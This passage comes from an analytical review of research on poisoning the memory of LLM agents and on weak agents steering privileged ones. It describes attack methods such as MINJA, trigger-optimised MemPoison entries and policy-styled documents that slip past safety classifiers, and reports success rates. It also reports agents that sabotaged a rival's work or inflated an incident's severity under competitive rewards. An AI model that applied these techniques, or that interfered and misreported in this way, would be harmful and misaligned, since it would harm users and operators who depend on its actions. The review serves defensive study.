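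The sceptic is asking for noninterference, which *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agent memory, uses as its behavioural definition of integrity. Roughly, the research agent does not interfere with the payments agent if the payments agent would take the same actions whatever the research agent wrote. If the graph is complete and has no path between them, noninterference follows. If there is a path, whether noninterference holds depends on what the model does with the text.

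A builder who wants to know whether tool permissions contain a compromised agent needs an upper bound on that agent's influence. The permission on refunds guarantees that the surrounding program refuses the research agent's call every time, whatever its model produces. A model that usually ignores bad notes gives no such guarantee, and how often it ignores them can change when the shop switches to a cheaper model or the attacker rewrites the text. The objection does hold against using the path to measure risk, because one system can fail weekly while another with an identical graph never fails.

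The upper bound on influence also holds only if the drawing is complete. If the support agent can edit delivery records and the payments agent checks those records before a refund, the order database is a second store, even if nobody set it up as memory. Leaving out its arrows makes the computed influence too small. Even after the owner closed the first store, the payments agent would still read what the support agent wrote in the order database.

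## Experiments on planting entries in agent memory

The calculation for the shop used invented probabilities for storage, retrieval and compliance. Researchers have measured all three in experiments, mostly with a single agent that both writes and reads the memory. The storage rate is the share of attempts that leave the harmful content in memory. The retrieval rate is the share of later searches that return it to an agent's context, and the effect rate is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

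Some studies measure an attack's success rate over all attempts and others only over attempts where the earlier steps worked, and the two rates can differ greatly. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack called InjecMEM succeeded in 76.6% of cases where the memory system had retrieved the entry, but in only 35.6% overall. Lin and colleagues warn against directly comparing success rates from different attack papers. For AgentPoison, an early attack from 2024 that assumed direct write access to the memory store, they give a success rate above 80%, while *SMSR* (2026), a proposal for a certified defence, gives 62.6% from end to end.

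Five studies supply most of the measurements. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary queries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack under conditions less favourable to the attacker. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on memories that store only selected facts. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared the ways entries get into memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed single entries through long series of tasks. The studies use conflicting names for the three rates.

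| Study | Name for the storage rate | Name for the retrieval rate | Name for the effect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Injection success | None | Attack success |
| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | Injection success (for Llama) | Injection success (for GPT-4o-mini) | Attack success |
| Wang and colleagues | Injection success | Retrieval success | Attack success |
| Dash and colleagues | Attack success | None | Retrieval success, counted only where storage succeeded |
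| Yang and colleagues | Insertion success | Retrieval success | Behavioural reach, counted per task or per run |

### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only outside content, such as a web page or an email. They distinguish four ways that content can become a memory entry, based on what triggers the write and what determines the entry's wording.

The most direct way to plant an entry is to put an explicit command to remember something in outside text that the agent reads. The model treats the command as an instruction and saves the entry.

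Builders often use the system prompt to tell an agent to save anything relevant, and the model applies this rule to each new passage it reads. An attacker then doesn't need to include a command to save. If the shop's research agent has such a rule, a false but plausible notice about a supplier may be enough to plant an entry in memory.

In compaction, the program has the model summarise the conversation into memory when the context window fills up or a session ends. The summarising prompt typically has no instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. A claim that appears several times looks important, so the model is more likely to keep it. The summary may also drop the claim's source, which can make an untrusted claim look trustworthy. An attacker can trigger compaction by supplying enough text.

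Some agents save the steps of a completed task as a reusable skill, including any harmful step that an attacker introduced. If the agent also revises its skills, it treats each run that finishes without an error as confirmation that the steps were sound.

To compare these routes, Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 cases and ran it on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. A second model inspected the memory after each task. The agent then received a related request in a new session, which tested whether the entry changed its behaviour. The "both" columns below show the product of the two published rates.

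| Route and attack | OpenClaw: stored | Acted on once stored | Both | Hermes: stored | Acted on once stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command, immediate | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Command, conditional on a common user reply | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Compaction, repeated claim | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
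| System-prompt rule, false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| System-prompt rule, false record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Procedure, harmful step | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

Across the attacks, the average end-to-end success rate was about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Both ran the same model, so the gap comes from the surrounding program. Hermes saves entries more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a stored entry reaches the model without a search. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The "acted on" figures for OpenClaw therefore depend on both whether the agent retrieves an entry and whether the entry then influences it, while those for Hermes depend almost entirely on the entry's influence.

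The benchmark delivered the harmful text somewhat artificially. For email, Slack and web browsing, it supplied the text as a labelled block, with an instruction to the agent to treat it as untrusted, instead of returning it through a tool.

### MINJA: ordinary queries to a shared memory

The attacker in Dong and colleagues' attack is a user of an agent that serves many people. The agent keeps a common memory of past queries and the reasoning it used to answer them. When a new query arrives, it retrieves similar records as worked examples. The attacker cannot edit the memory or change other users' queries.

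The attacker wants a question about one patient, for example, to produce an answer about another. The attacker's queries lead the agent to write reasoning that links the two patients, and each successive query contains less of the leading text. The agent's memory ends up holding an ordinary-looking question with faulty reasoning attached, which similarity search readily returns when someone else asks about the same patient. In the assumed design, user feedback helps determine which records the agent keeps, so attackers can give their own records positive feedback.

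Dong and colleagues tried this on three kinds of agent:

- a shopping agent using GPT-4 or GPT-4o, in a simulated shop with 1.18 million products
- a medical-records agent using GPT-4, on two hospital databases
- a question-answering agent using GPT-4 or GPT-4o, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects

On average, 98.2% of attempts to inject a record succeeded, and 76.8% of attacks produced the intended faulty reasoning. The second figure also reflects retrieval, because an attack could succeed only if the victim's query retrieved the injected record.

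MINJA shows that someone without special access can influence what an agent does for other people. The attack also produces records that are hard to trace, because the agent wrote the faulty reasoning itself.

### Memories that keep only selected facts

MINJA relies on the agent saving its reasoning more or less intact. Many memory systems don't do this. Mem0, LangMem and A-Mem use a language model to extract or summarise information before storing it, which can break up or discard an attacker's carefully built record.

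Wang and colleagues designed an attack, also called MemPoison, to survive this step. It uses a trigger, a short phrase that later activates the entry. They optimise the trigger to resemble a name, because models tend to keep names unchanged when rewriting, and link it to the harmful claim in a single statement so that the two stay together. The optimisation also places texts containing the trigger close together in the vector space, so a query containing the trigger retrieves the entry.

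The researchers tested personal, medical and financial agents, each with 2,000 legitimate entries already in memory. They normally planted one harmful entry in one turn of conversation. Each cell gives the range across the three agents, and "retrieved" means that the harmful entry ranked first.

| Attack | Memory | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | Plain store | 100% | 6–45% | 6–45% |
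| MINJA | A-Mem | 44–72% | 23–33% | 11–26% |
| MINJA | LangMem | 27–98% | 1–5% | 1–3% |
| MINJA | Mem0 | 17–53% | 6–17% | 3–14% |
| MemPoison | Plain store | 100% | 92–100% | 92–99% |
| MemPoison | A-Mem | 98–100% | 91–94% | 89–90% |
| MemPoison | LangMem | 91–100% | 79–90% | 77–83% |
| MemPoison | Mem0 | 94–98% | 94–98% | 91–95% |

A third condition shows that storing a harmful claim achieves little by itself. When Wang and colleagues planted the claim without a trigger, the memories stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts, but it never ranked first in a search. The test questions came from general datasets, so there was no particular reason for them to match the claim.

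MemPoison's high rates apply only to queries that contain the trigger phrase. An attacker would have to get that phrase into the victim's query, perhaps by hiding it in a document the agent handles. In the shop, the payments agent gets its requests from the shop's own systems, so the phrase might have to arrive in an invoice or a customer's message that those systems pass on.

The low rates for MINJA should also be read with caution, because they come from a paper promoting a rival attack and MINJA is poorly suited to planting one entry in one turn. In the plain store, this version of MINJA cut the personal agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 93% to 46%, which an owner would probably notice.

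### One entry over many later tasks

Yang and colleagues measured all three stages over longer periods. They ran office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in sequence, each as a new session, and added harmful text to one tool result in the first session. The attacker did nothing afterwards. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with one of five memory systems.

In series where all tasks belonged to one application, four of the systems stored at least part of the harmful text in about 98% or more of runs, and Mem0 did so in 61%. Retrieval varied more, from 33% of later tasks with Graphiti to 90% with A-Mem. In one Graphiti run, the memory contained the harmful text word for word, but searches returned only extracted facts that left it out. The agent followed the attacker's objective in 8% to 21% of later tasks. When a stronger model refined the text using feedback from trial runs, the range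 rose to between 9% and 46%. For A-Mem and Letta, most of the gain came from the agent acting more often on what it retrieved.

These results also give some evidence of whether successes cluster, which mattered in the calculation over repeated tasks. With the unrefined text, Letta's agent followed the attacker at least once in 16.7% of runs, and it did so on 15.3% of all later tasks. The closeness of these figures suggests that when the attack worked in a run, it worked on nearly every task. With A-Mem the figures were 45.7% and 21.0%, so successes were more scattered.

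Entries also spread into later notes. With A-Mem and the refined text, 63% of the tasks that retrieved harmful content drew on at least one entry that had picked it up after the first session. In mixed series of up to 60 tasks, the effect weakened as more tasks passed in four systems, but in Letta it stayed at around 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later. Wang and colleagues found that their entry still worked on 90% to 95% of triggered queries after 40 rounds of harmless conversation in which the memory merged, updated or forgot entries.

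A planted entry may also have no visible effect for some time. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks he studied with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. The attacks covered chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. The last two could pass checks that examined each step separately, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. The account supports testing agents over whole sequences, but it gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often delayed attacks work. *Hidden in Memory* studies the same kind of delay with fabricated memories about a user, planted through documents, web pages or code repositories.

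Some attacks persist only if the memory store keeps duplicate entries. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, because when memory is searched by similarity, the attack requires the agent to save the same text hundreds of times. Simple deduplication would stop that.

### Stores that already hold legitimate entries

A memory in regular use contains many legitimate entries that compete with the harmful one. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating MINJA on a medical-records agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. After they added six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama.

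With GPT-4o-mini, much of the fall in the attack's success rate happened at retrieval. The agent retrieved the three closest records, and the share of attempts in which at least one was harmful dropped from 100% to 27%. The success rate rose again when the agent retrieved more records, to 20% with five and 38% with ten. By then the attacker was planting four records, so a store with six legitimate ones held ten in total, and an agent retrieving ten always had the harmful ones in its context. The attack still succeeded less often than with an empty store, so the legitimate records seem to have influenced the model's answer as well as crowding out the harmful ones. The Llama results support this, since that agent stored nearly all the harmful records but acted on none of them when it retrieved three records.

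The experiment was small, with one pair of patients and one question. The plan was to try 50 wordings of the attack, but 6.67% is not a possible share of 50 attempts. The agent also compared queries by counting the character changes needed to turn one into another, whereas most large stores compare meanings. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack. That is likely for patients with long histories, but the difficulty depends on how many legitimate entries resemble the query, so the total can be misleading. For example, the shop may have thousands of notes but none about a kettle recalled this morning.

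Larger tests support a weaker version of the claim. Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 48 earlier conversations before starting a mixed series of tasks. Every system retrieved the harmful content less often, and the attacks had less effect, than in the same series with an empty memory. Letta retrieved the harmful content in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and its agent never acted on it. Attacks still worked on the other four systems. Memora's agent followed the attacker in only 5.3% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of runs. A full store offered little protection when queries contained the trigger. In tests by Wang and colleagues, these queries retrieved the single planted entry more than 95% of the time as the number of legitimate entries rose from 1,000 to 7,000.

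### Filtering what gets written

Dash and colleagues tested four existing defences against prompt injection as filters on what enters memory. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It detected 84% of attacks that contained recognisable commands but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help.

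Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues instead used a model to help score each candidate entry for trustworthiness. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, which kept malicious entries out but left the memory useless. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with perfect scores, and 54 of those were malicious. Wang and colleagues used an auxiliary model to paraphrase both entries and queries, but their attack still succeeded in 77% to 89% of cases. Rejecting text that a language model scored as statistically unusual lowered the success rate to 40% at the strictest setting, but accuracy on ordinary questions was 71% at that setting, compared with 86% at the loosest.

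The model that decides what to store can matter more than any of these. When Wang and colleagues attacked Hermes, whose own model chooses what to remember, Claude Opus 4.6 stored the harmful entry in 20% of attempts and the attack succeeded in 12%. Several other models stored it every time. In their main set-up, where a separate memory component wrote the entries, the attack succeeded 88% of the time with the same Claude model. A shop owner who gives the research agent a cheap model because its tools are harmless may therefore make an attack more likely to succeed.

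### When a different agent reads the entry

In these experiments, the agent that reads the harmful entry is generally the same one that stored it, and it has the same tools both times. In MINJA, many users share one memory, but a single agent answers them all. Dash and colleagues exclude stores shared between users. None of the five studies measures whether a payments agent's searches would find a research agent's notes, or whether the payments agent's model would make a consequential tool call based on them.

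Some results bear indirectly on the first question. In the mixed series, Yang and colleagues found that with four of the five memory systems, an entry aimed at one application could affect tasks in another, though less often than tasks in its own. The agent retrieved entries less often across applications and was much less likely to act on those it did retrieve. A payments agent might likewise find most web notes irrelevant to a refund, but a recall notice for the product being returned would be highly relevant.

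The effect of a planted entry also depends on whether the agent reading it can check it. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a student project at Stanford University, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that became good at getting entries stored and retrieved. But the target agent often saw the false entry and still gave the right answer, because it could look up the true value with a tool. The shop's payments agent cannot look up orders, so it has less to check a note against.

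The closest evidence on entries from other agents comes from *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark by Gao and colleagues that shares its name with Wang and colleagues' attack. Across ten undefended agents, poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's target. Entries from another agent or a tool corrupted responses more often than entries from a user. This comparison is between channels and does not isolate the effect of a difference in permissions between an entry's writer and its reader.

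## Experiments in which one agent steers a more powerful one

A harmful note from the research agent loses the shop money only if the payments agent reads it and pays someone. Some researchers have put a weak agent and a privileged one in the same system and recorded what the privileged one did. In most of these experiments, the weak agent sent the privileged one a message instead of leaving a note in shared memory.

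That difference matters for the shop, where the research agent never messages the payments agent. The framework delivers a live message to its recipient during the same run, whereas a stored entry may sit for days before a search finds it. Group chats share features of both because a message also stays in the shared history. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it can affect every downstream agent from there. An attack through a chat counts here as a live message if the recipient acted on it straight away.

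### Requests to a more powerful agent

Ji and colleagues, whose formal model leaves out writes to a store, also demonstrated an attack in a smart-home scenario. They used AIOS-AutoGen, a version of AutoGen for a platform that runs agents like applications on an operating system. The user installs a third-party web browser that comes with a search agent, which can run Google searches. Another agent, already on the system, manages the door locks and can open them.

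The search agent has no access to the locks, but its instructions, which the user cannot see, tell it to have the front door opened before each search. When the user asks for a search, the agent broadcasts a message asking the other agents to open the door, and the lock agent unlocks it. In a variant, the search agent is benign and the attacker places the instruction in content that the agent retrieves. Ji and colleagues also ran proofs of concept on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT. Agents in AIOS-MetaGPT message each other one to one, so the attack does not depend on broadcasting.

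Ji and colleagues don't report a number of trials or a success rate, so the lock agent may have complied every time or only occasionally. They explain that they used a case study because large benchmarks for such attacks did not exist. They call this weakness "pervasive" in leading multi-agent systems, but one scenario on three frameworks, two of them versions of AutoGen, is weak support for that claim. The demonstration does show that the attack is possible, and that the permission on the lock did not stop it because the agent that opened the door was allowed to.

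In 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a set of demonstrations built with Google's Agent Development Kit. An orchestrating agent assigns work to a web agent and a code-execution agent. When the user asks for a summary of a web page, the page leads the web agent to pass a task to the code agent, which runs the attacker's code. This reproduces an attack by Triedman and colleagues, who, according to Trail of Bits, got several multi-agent systems to run harmful code even when individual agents had recognised the prompt as unsafe. The demonstrations are teaching examples, with no reported trial counts or success rates.

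In another of them, the web agent visits a page that leads it to save a harmful preference about how to handle code to its memory. When it later visits a second page that contains code, the saved preference makes it hand the code to the code agent, which runs it. The preference stays in the web agent's own memory, and only a live message reaches the more powerful code agent. In the shop, this attack would fail at the last step because the payments agent takes no messages from the research agent.

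Another demonstration shows that agents can easily end up with a shared store that nobody designed. The code agent can create web pages and the web agent can visit them, so a page written by the code agent works as a stored entry for the web agent. The privileged code agent can therefore influence the weaker web agent, which then saves a harmful preference and sends more code back to the code agent.

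Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, ran a more controlled comparison of LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and the agent program OpenClaw, using GPT-4o mini for all four. In one of the twelve experiments, a planner that can only read a maintenance request writes an instruction, which the system passes unchecked to an executor that can run shell commands. This experiment used two requests, one for a remote maintenance session and one openly asking for an outgoing interactive shell. In another experiment, a component that can only decode text passes its output to one that can create files.

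An attack counted as a success only if the forbidden effect occurred, not if an agent merely proposed the command. Lazer and colleagues conclude that delegation between agents exposed weaknesses in authorisation, although explicit checks and execution safeguards prevented particular operations in protected configurations. They also tested memory poisoning, with 84 clean and 72 poisoned records in long-term memory, and found that false records could influence agents' answers. Those experiments did not measure tool calls. The study therefore did not test memory and a permission boundary in the same experiment.

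### Stored entries among agents of equal standing

Nakamura and colleagues attacked the blackboards in their testbed, Terrarium. Ten agents running GPT-4.1-mini, each with its own preferences, had to schedule meetings, and the researchers scored the group's result from 0 to 100. In one attack, a malicious participant altered its own messages and misreported its preferences. In another, an outside attacker poisoned the agents' communication one to three times.

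| Condition | Group's score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 81.8 ± 9.0 |
| One malicious agent | 81.7 ± 9.6 |
| Outside attacker, one poisoning | 80.8 ± 7.8 |
| Outside attacker, two poisonings | 80.6 ± 8.9 |
| Outside attacker, three poisonings | 79.1 ± 5.4 |

Nakamura and colleagues state that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system, but they later describe the loss of utility as not significant. The scores support the later statement. More poisonings lowered the score further, but even three reduced it by less than three points.

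Other attacks on the blackboard worked every time. An agent told to keep others' private information secret disclosed it to a later agent that asked, and a judging model rated the disclosed information as fully accurate. Flooding the agents' context with text caused an error in all 30 runs. Neither attack steers an agent towards a chosen action, though flooding could stop a payments agent from working. The agents were also peers that controlled different meetings, and none had more power than the others. The small drop in the group's score therefore does not show whether a targeted entry could get a privileged agent to make a particular tool call.

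Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied entries that look like company policy. They built a LangGraph pipeline in which one agent retrieves governance rules, a second summarises the obligations and a third writes a report. All three read the same persistent ChromaDB vector database, which held 90 ordinary documents. The attacker uploads one document in the style of a compliance policy. It leads the agents to put customer numbers, patient numbers or other identifiers in reports where the real rules forbid them, although it contains no command to override anything.

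Of 70 such documents, 65 had an effect and passed two safety classifiers, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, at every check. With gpt-oss-20b, a successful document raised the share of the three agents that broke the rule by 0.69 on average. Across five models, the average increase ranged from 0.51 to 0.69. These averages exclude the five documents that had no measurable effect. In 59 of the 65 cases, the model's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority for including the identifier.

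According to the abstract, four classifiers detected nothing, but in the detailed results LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the cases at the final report, and WildGuard flagged 30% there and 14% on upload. AprielGuard, which its developers trained on memory poisoning, flagged all ten test entries modelled on MINJA and AgentPoison but none of the policy documents. When Ahad and colleagues stripped five documents to bare directives, WildGuard caught four and AprielGuard one. This suggests that the official style hides the attack, at least from WildGuard, though five documents is a small test.

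The measured rate of harm depends on the detection method. A plain text search found the forbidden field in 19% of outputs, while a judging model found it in 88%. Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to outputs that convey the identifier without naming the field. That may be right, but the high figures still depend heavily on one judging model.

Ahad and colleagues took 64 failures caused by a planted document and used three published methods to look for the cause in the logs. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and the other 32 to memory, and the third found every case ambiguous. They call this the Misattribution Gap. Their main claim is that a sound model reading a poisoned store can produce exactly the same logs as a misaligned model reading a clean one. An organisation that sees only the logs may therefore retrain its model and leave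 the harmful entry in place.

The argument applies to an auditor who examines the model and its outputs but not the store. Someone who can change the store can run a better test by removing entries one at a time and rerunning the pipeline. This test identified the responsible document in 21 of 24 cases where it could give an answer, and it raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases. The shop's owner could do the same after a wrongful refund if the store still held the entries as they were when the payments agent read them.

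The harm also lasted across sessions. Ahad and colleagues ran 14 of the strongest documents with four models and wrote each session's output back into the database. By the fifth session, the share of outputs without a violation had fallen to 19% of its starting level, and it was no higher after twenty sessions. In a small trial with AutoGen, four of five documents worked without modification.

None of this tests a permission boundary. The attacker uploads a document directly, so no weak agent has to write it, and the attack produces a sentence in a report, not a tool call. Lin and colleagues describe work by Das and colleagues (2026) in which the writer is itself an agent. Das and colleagues gave agents misaligned goals through their system prompts, and the agents could record those goals in persistent state for a later agent to pursue, even one running a different model. When the researchers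 disabled the memory interface, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. Lin and colleagues do not mention any difference in permissions between the agents.

### Stored entries across a permission boundary

Few experiments combine a stored entry with unequal permissions. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each on a LangGraph pipeline of four agents that communicate through a shared state object. A Supervisor passes each task along in a fixed order, a Researcher retrieves documents, a Validator approves or rejects the task, and an Executor can change a database built from 1,000 Enron email headers.

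In the shared-memory poisoning attack, all 72 unsafe attempts reached execution when the system had no defences. The attack replaced the Validator with a routine that forges the approval the Executor waits for. The Executor does not run a language model. It is conventional code that acts on whatever the Validator approves, so it also acts on a forged approval. The result shows the risk of making one part of a shared state object the only authorisation for a consequential action, but it does not measure whether a note can persuade a privileged model.

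In a more relevant attack from the same study, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval, with a confidence score and a claim about its origin. The Validator, a language model, read the resulting summary from the shared state without learning where it came from. The Validator approved none of the 72 unsafe attempts.

The planted text produced no unsafe actions, but the Validator also rejected 59% of the legitimate tasks, apparently because the fabricated approval made them look suspicious. In a version of the system with authorisation checks, removing such claims before review cut rejections of legitimate tasks from 49% to 7%, which supports that explanation. The attack would therefore have been quite effective for someone who wanted to disrupt the work.

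The shop's payments agent may not resist as well as the Validator did, because it has a different job. The Validator had to judge whether a task should go ahead, so it had good reason to notice an unexplained claim of approval. A false recall notice would give a payments agent handling a refund a reason to pay without claiming that anyone had approved the payment. All the trials also used one model, Gemma 4 31B, on the same 60 tasks.

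*ToolFence* (2026), which proposes an authorisation system for agents with tools, measured actual tool calls after an attacker had planted instructions in persistent shared memory. The planted entry was meant to make an agent call a tool of the attacker's choice when a later task's search returned it as past experience. Across ten agents and 400 cases, the attack worked less than 5% of the time. Because this rate was too low to compare defences well, the main evaluation combined memory poisoning with harmful tool results. The experiment includes shared memory and a consequential tool call, but the attacker, not a weaker agent, writes the entry.

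Ji and colleagues also tested a smart home in which two people had different permissions. A guest could leave messages but not open the door, and a single agent later read the messages for the owner. The agent ran under CaMeL, a defence that uses the owner's request to fix the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text, so the guest's message could not add a call. But when the owner asked the agent to grant access to a family member whose ID was in a recent message, the attacker's text replaced the ID, and the agent let in the wrong person. This test resembles the shop more than the lock agent's broadcast does, in that the harmful text sat in storage until someone with more authority needed information from it. Ji and colleagues give no success rate for this test either.

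| Experiment | Live message or stored entry? | Did permissions differ? | Action or effect | Trials and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, lock agent | Live message | Yes, web search and door lock | Door unlocked | Demonstrations on three frameworks, no rate |
| Trail of Bits, web page | Live message | Yes, web access and code execution | Attacker's code run | Demonstration, no rate |
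| Lazer and colleagues, planner and executor | Live message | Yes, reading requests and running commands | Shell command | Two requests on four frameworks; delegation exposed weaknesses |
| Trail of Bits, saved preference | Entry in the weak agent's memory, then a live message | Yes, web access and code execution | Attacker's code run | Demonstration, no rate |
| Nakamura and colleagues, poisoned communication | Stored entry on a blackboard | No | Worse meeting schedule | Loss of up to 2.7 points, not significant |
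| Ahad and colleagues | Stored entry | Not tested | Forbidden identifier in a report | 65 of 70 documents worked and passed two classifiers |
| *ToolFence* | Stored entry | Not tested between agents | Attacker's choice of tool called | Under 5% of 400 cases |
| Ji and colleagues, guest's message | Stored entry | Between people, with one agent | Door access for the wrong person | Demonstration, no rate |
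| Safin and colleagues, forged approval | Stored entry in a state object | Yes, approving tasks and changing a database | Unsafe task executed | 72 of 72, by construction |
| Safin and colleagues, retrieved document | Stored entry in a state object | Yes, retrieving documents and approving tasks | No unsafe task executed | 0 of 72, but 59% of legitimate tasks blocked |

Even the last two rows match the shop only loosely. In those experiments, a state object passes from step to step within one task, so the agent reads the entry right away and doesn't have to find it among thousands of others. No experiment in the table has a language-model agent with consequential tools retrieve a weaker agent's note in a later session. The shop's owner needs to know how often an attack by that route would succeed, which for now can only be estimated by combining studies of its parts.

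### From messages to entries

The message experiments show that a privileged model sometimes acts on text from a weaker agent, which bears on the last of the three steps in the shop's calculation. This finding also applies to a shared store, because an entry that a search has copied into the payments agent's context is text from the research agent, just as a message would be.

These experiments leave out storage and retrieval. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) points out that an entry has no influence if no search returns it. With the invented figures used earlier, the attack could succeed in at most $0.8\times0.3=24\%$ of single tasks, even if the payments agent always obeyed what it read. This limit doesn't apply to a message that the framework always delivers.

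The comparison can reverse over time. If retrieval varies independently between tasks, the payments agent has a $0.8\times(1-0.7^{20})\approx80\%$ chance of reading the entry at least once in 20 tasks, with no further action by the attacker after the first day. A live message takes effect only once unless the attacker resends it or the recipient saves it. However, its sender can choose when to send it, as the search agent did when it asked for the door at every search, while a memory entry has to be relevant to whatever task comes up.

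It is also unclear whether a model obeys an entry more or less readily than a message. A message can ask the recipient to do its normal job, such as asking a lock agent to open a door. An agent usually reads an entry during another task, and the entry has to change how that task goes, which might make it weaker. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites work by Patlan and colleagues in which agents could be more vulnerable to injected memories than to direct injections, because they treated a harmful record as established context. Ji and colleagues' single-agent tests fit that finding, since retrieved content caused financial harm far more often than tool results did. The low rate in *ToolFence* does not fit it, although that rate could come from poor retrieval as easily as from the models resisting.

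The lock and code-execution attacks rely on requests to act, but an entry in the shared store can also work by stating a false fact, such as a recall that never happened, and leaving the payments agent to draw the obvious conclusion. The policy documents in Ahad and colleagues' study worked in roughly this way. A model that has learned to refuse suspicious requests from other agents may therefore still be misled by what it reads in the store. Testing this would require giving the same privileged agent the same false claim once in a message from another agent and once in the store, then comparing what it does.

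### Harm between agents that nobody compromised

Agents on shared infrastructure can also damage each other's work without an attacker. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied two agents that must each finish a software release on the same build system. Both run the same model in separate contexts. Their role lets them cancel or restart any job, but a written record assigns each agent only its own release. Nobody injects text into their context or tells them to interfere.

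In the competitive version, an agent's reward depends on both its own score $S_i$ and its rival's score $S_j$. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the difference between them counts:

$$R_i=(1-\lambda)S_i+\lambda\left(50+\frac{S_i-S_j}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda=1$, an agent receives a reward of 0 when its release is failing, with a score of 0, and its rival's is succeeding, with a score of 100. If the agent cancels one of the rival's jobs, the rival's score also drops to 0 and the agent's reward rises to 50.

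Kanchi varied the reward, whether the agent's list of possible actions included interfering with the rival, and whether the agent was told the consequence of interfering. Each cell below shows the number of episodes, out of 52, in which an agent acted on its rival's release.

| Reward | Interference listed as an option | Consequence stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
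| Independent | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the tools and permissions to interfere in every condition, but they never did in the 624 episodes where the list left that option out. Permissions are therefore a poor predictor of how often an agent will do harm. The result was nearly the same in a second setting, a queue of security incidents, where GLM-5 interfered in one of ten episodes when the option wasn't listed.

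Kanchi presented the list of options to the agents directly and did not test whether a note stored in shared memory could have the same effect. A note that mentions an available action and its benefit contains no command, so a filter looking for commands might let it through.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 episodes. However, only 20 of those episodes used the incident-queue condition, in which Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 had each interfered nine times out of ten. Kanchi also warns that Opus 5.5 may have recognised the test. The newer models' explanations for not interfering were mostly about harm and fairness, and less often about the work belonging to someone else.

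Kanchi then enforced the written assignments in the incident queue, either with a fixed rule or with a second model that reviewed each call. Both methods stopped all interference with the rival's incident. Before enforcement, Sonnet 4.5's rival missed an avoidable deadline in 15 of 40 episodes and DeepSeek's in 14. Enforcement cut these counts to at most one.

An agent could still harm its rival by exaggerating the severity of its own incident. The queue gives its next slot to the incident with the highest severity, and each agent may set the severity of its own, so an agent could take the slot without touching anything that belonged to its rival. Neither defence blocked this, and in one episode it made the rival miss its deadline. The scheduler is ordinary code that can't be persuaded by text, but its position resembles that of the payments agent because it uses its own authority to act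 on a false value that another agent was permitted to write.

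## What has been observed in deployed systems

Most of the experiments described so far ran on systems that researchers had assembled for testing. Security researchers have also found parts of the same attack path in products that people use, usually by attacking their own accounts or machines. These tests show that the products have weaknesses, but there is much less evidence on whether criminals have exploited them.

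### Coding agents on one machine

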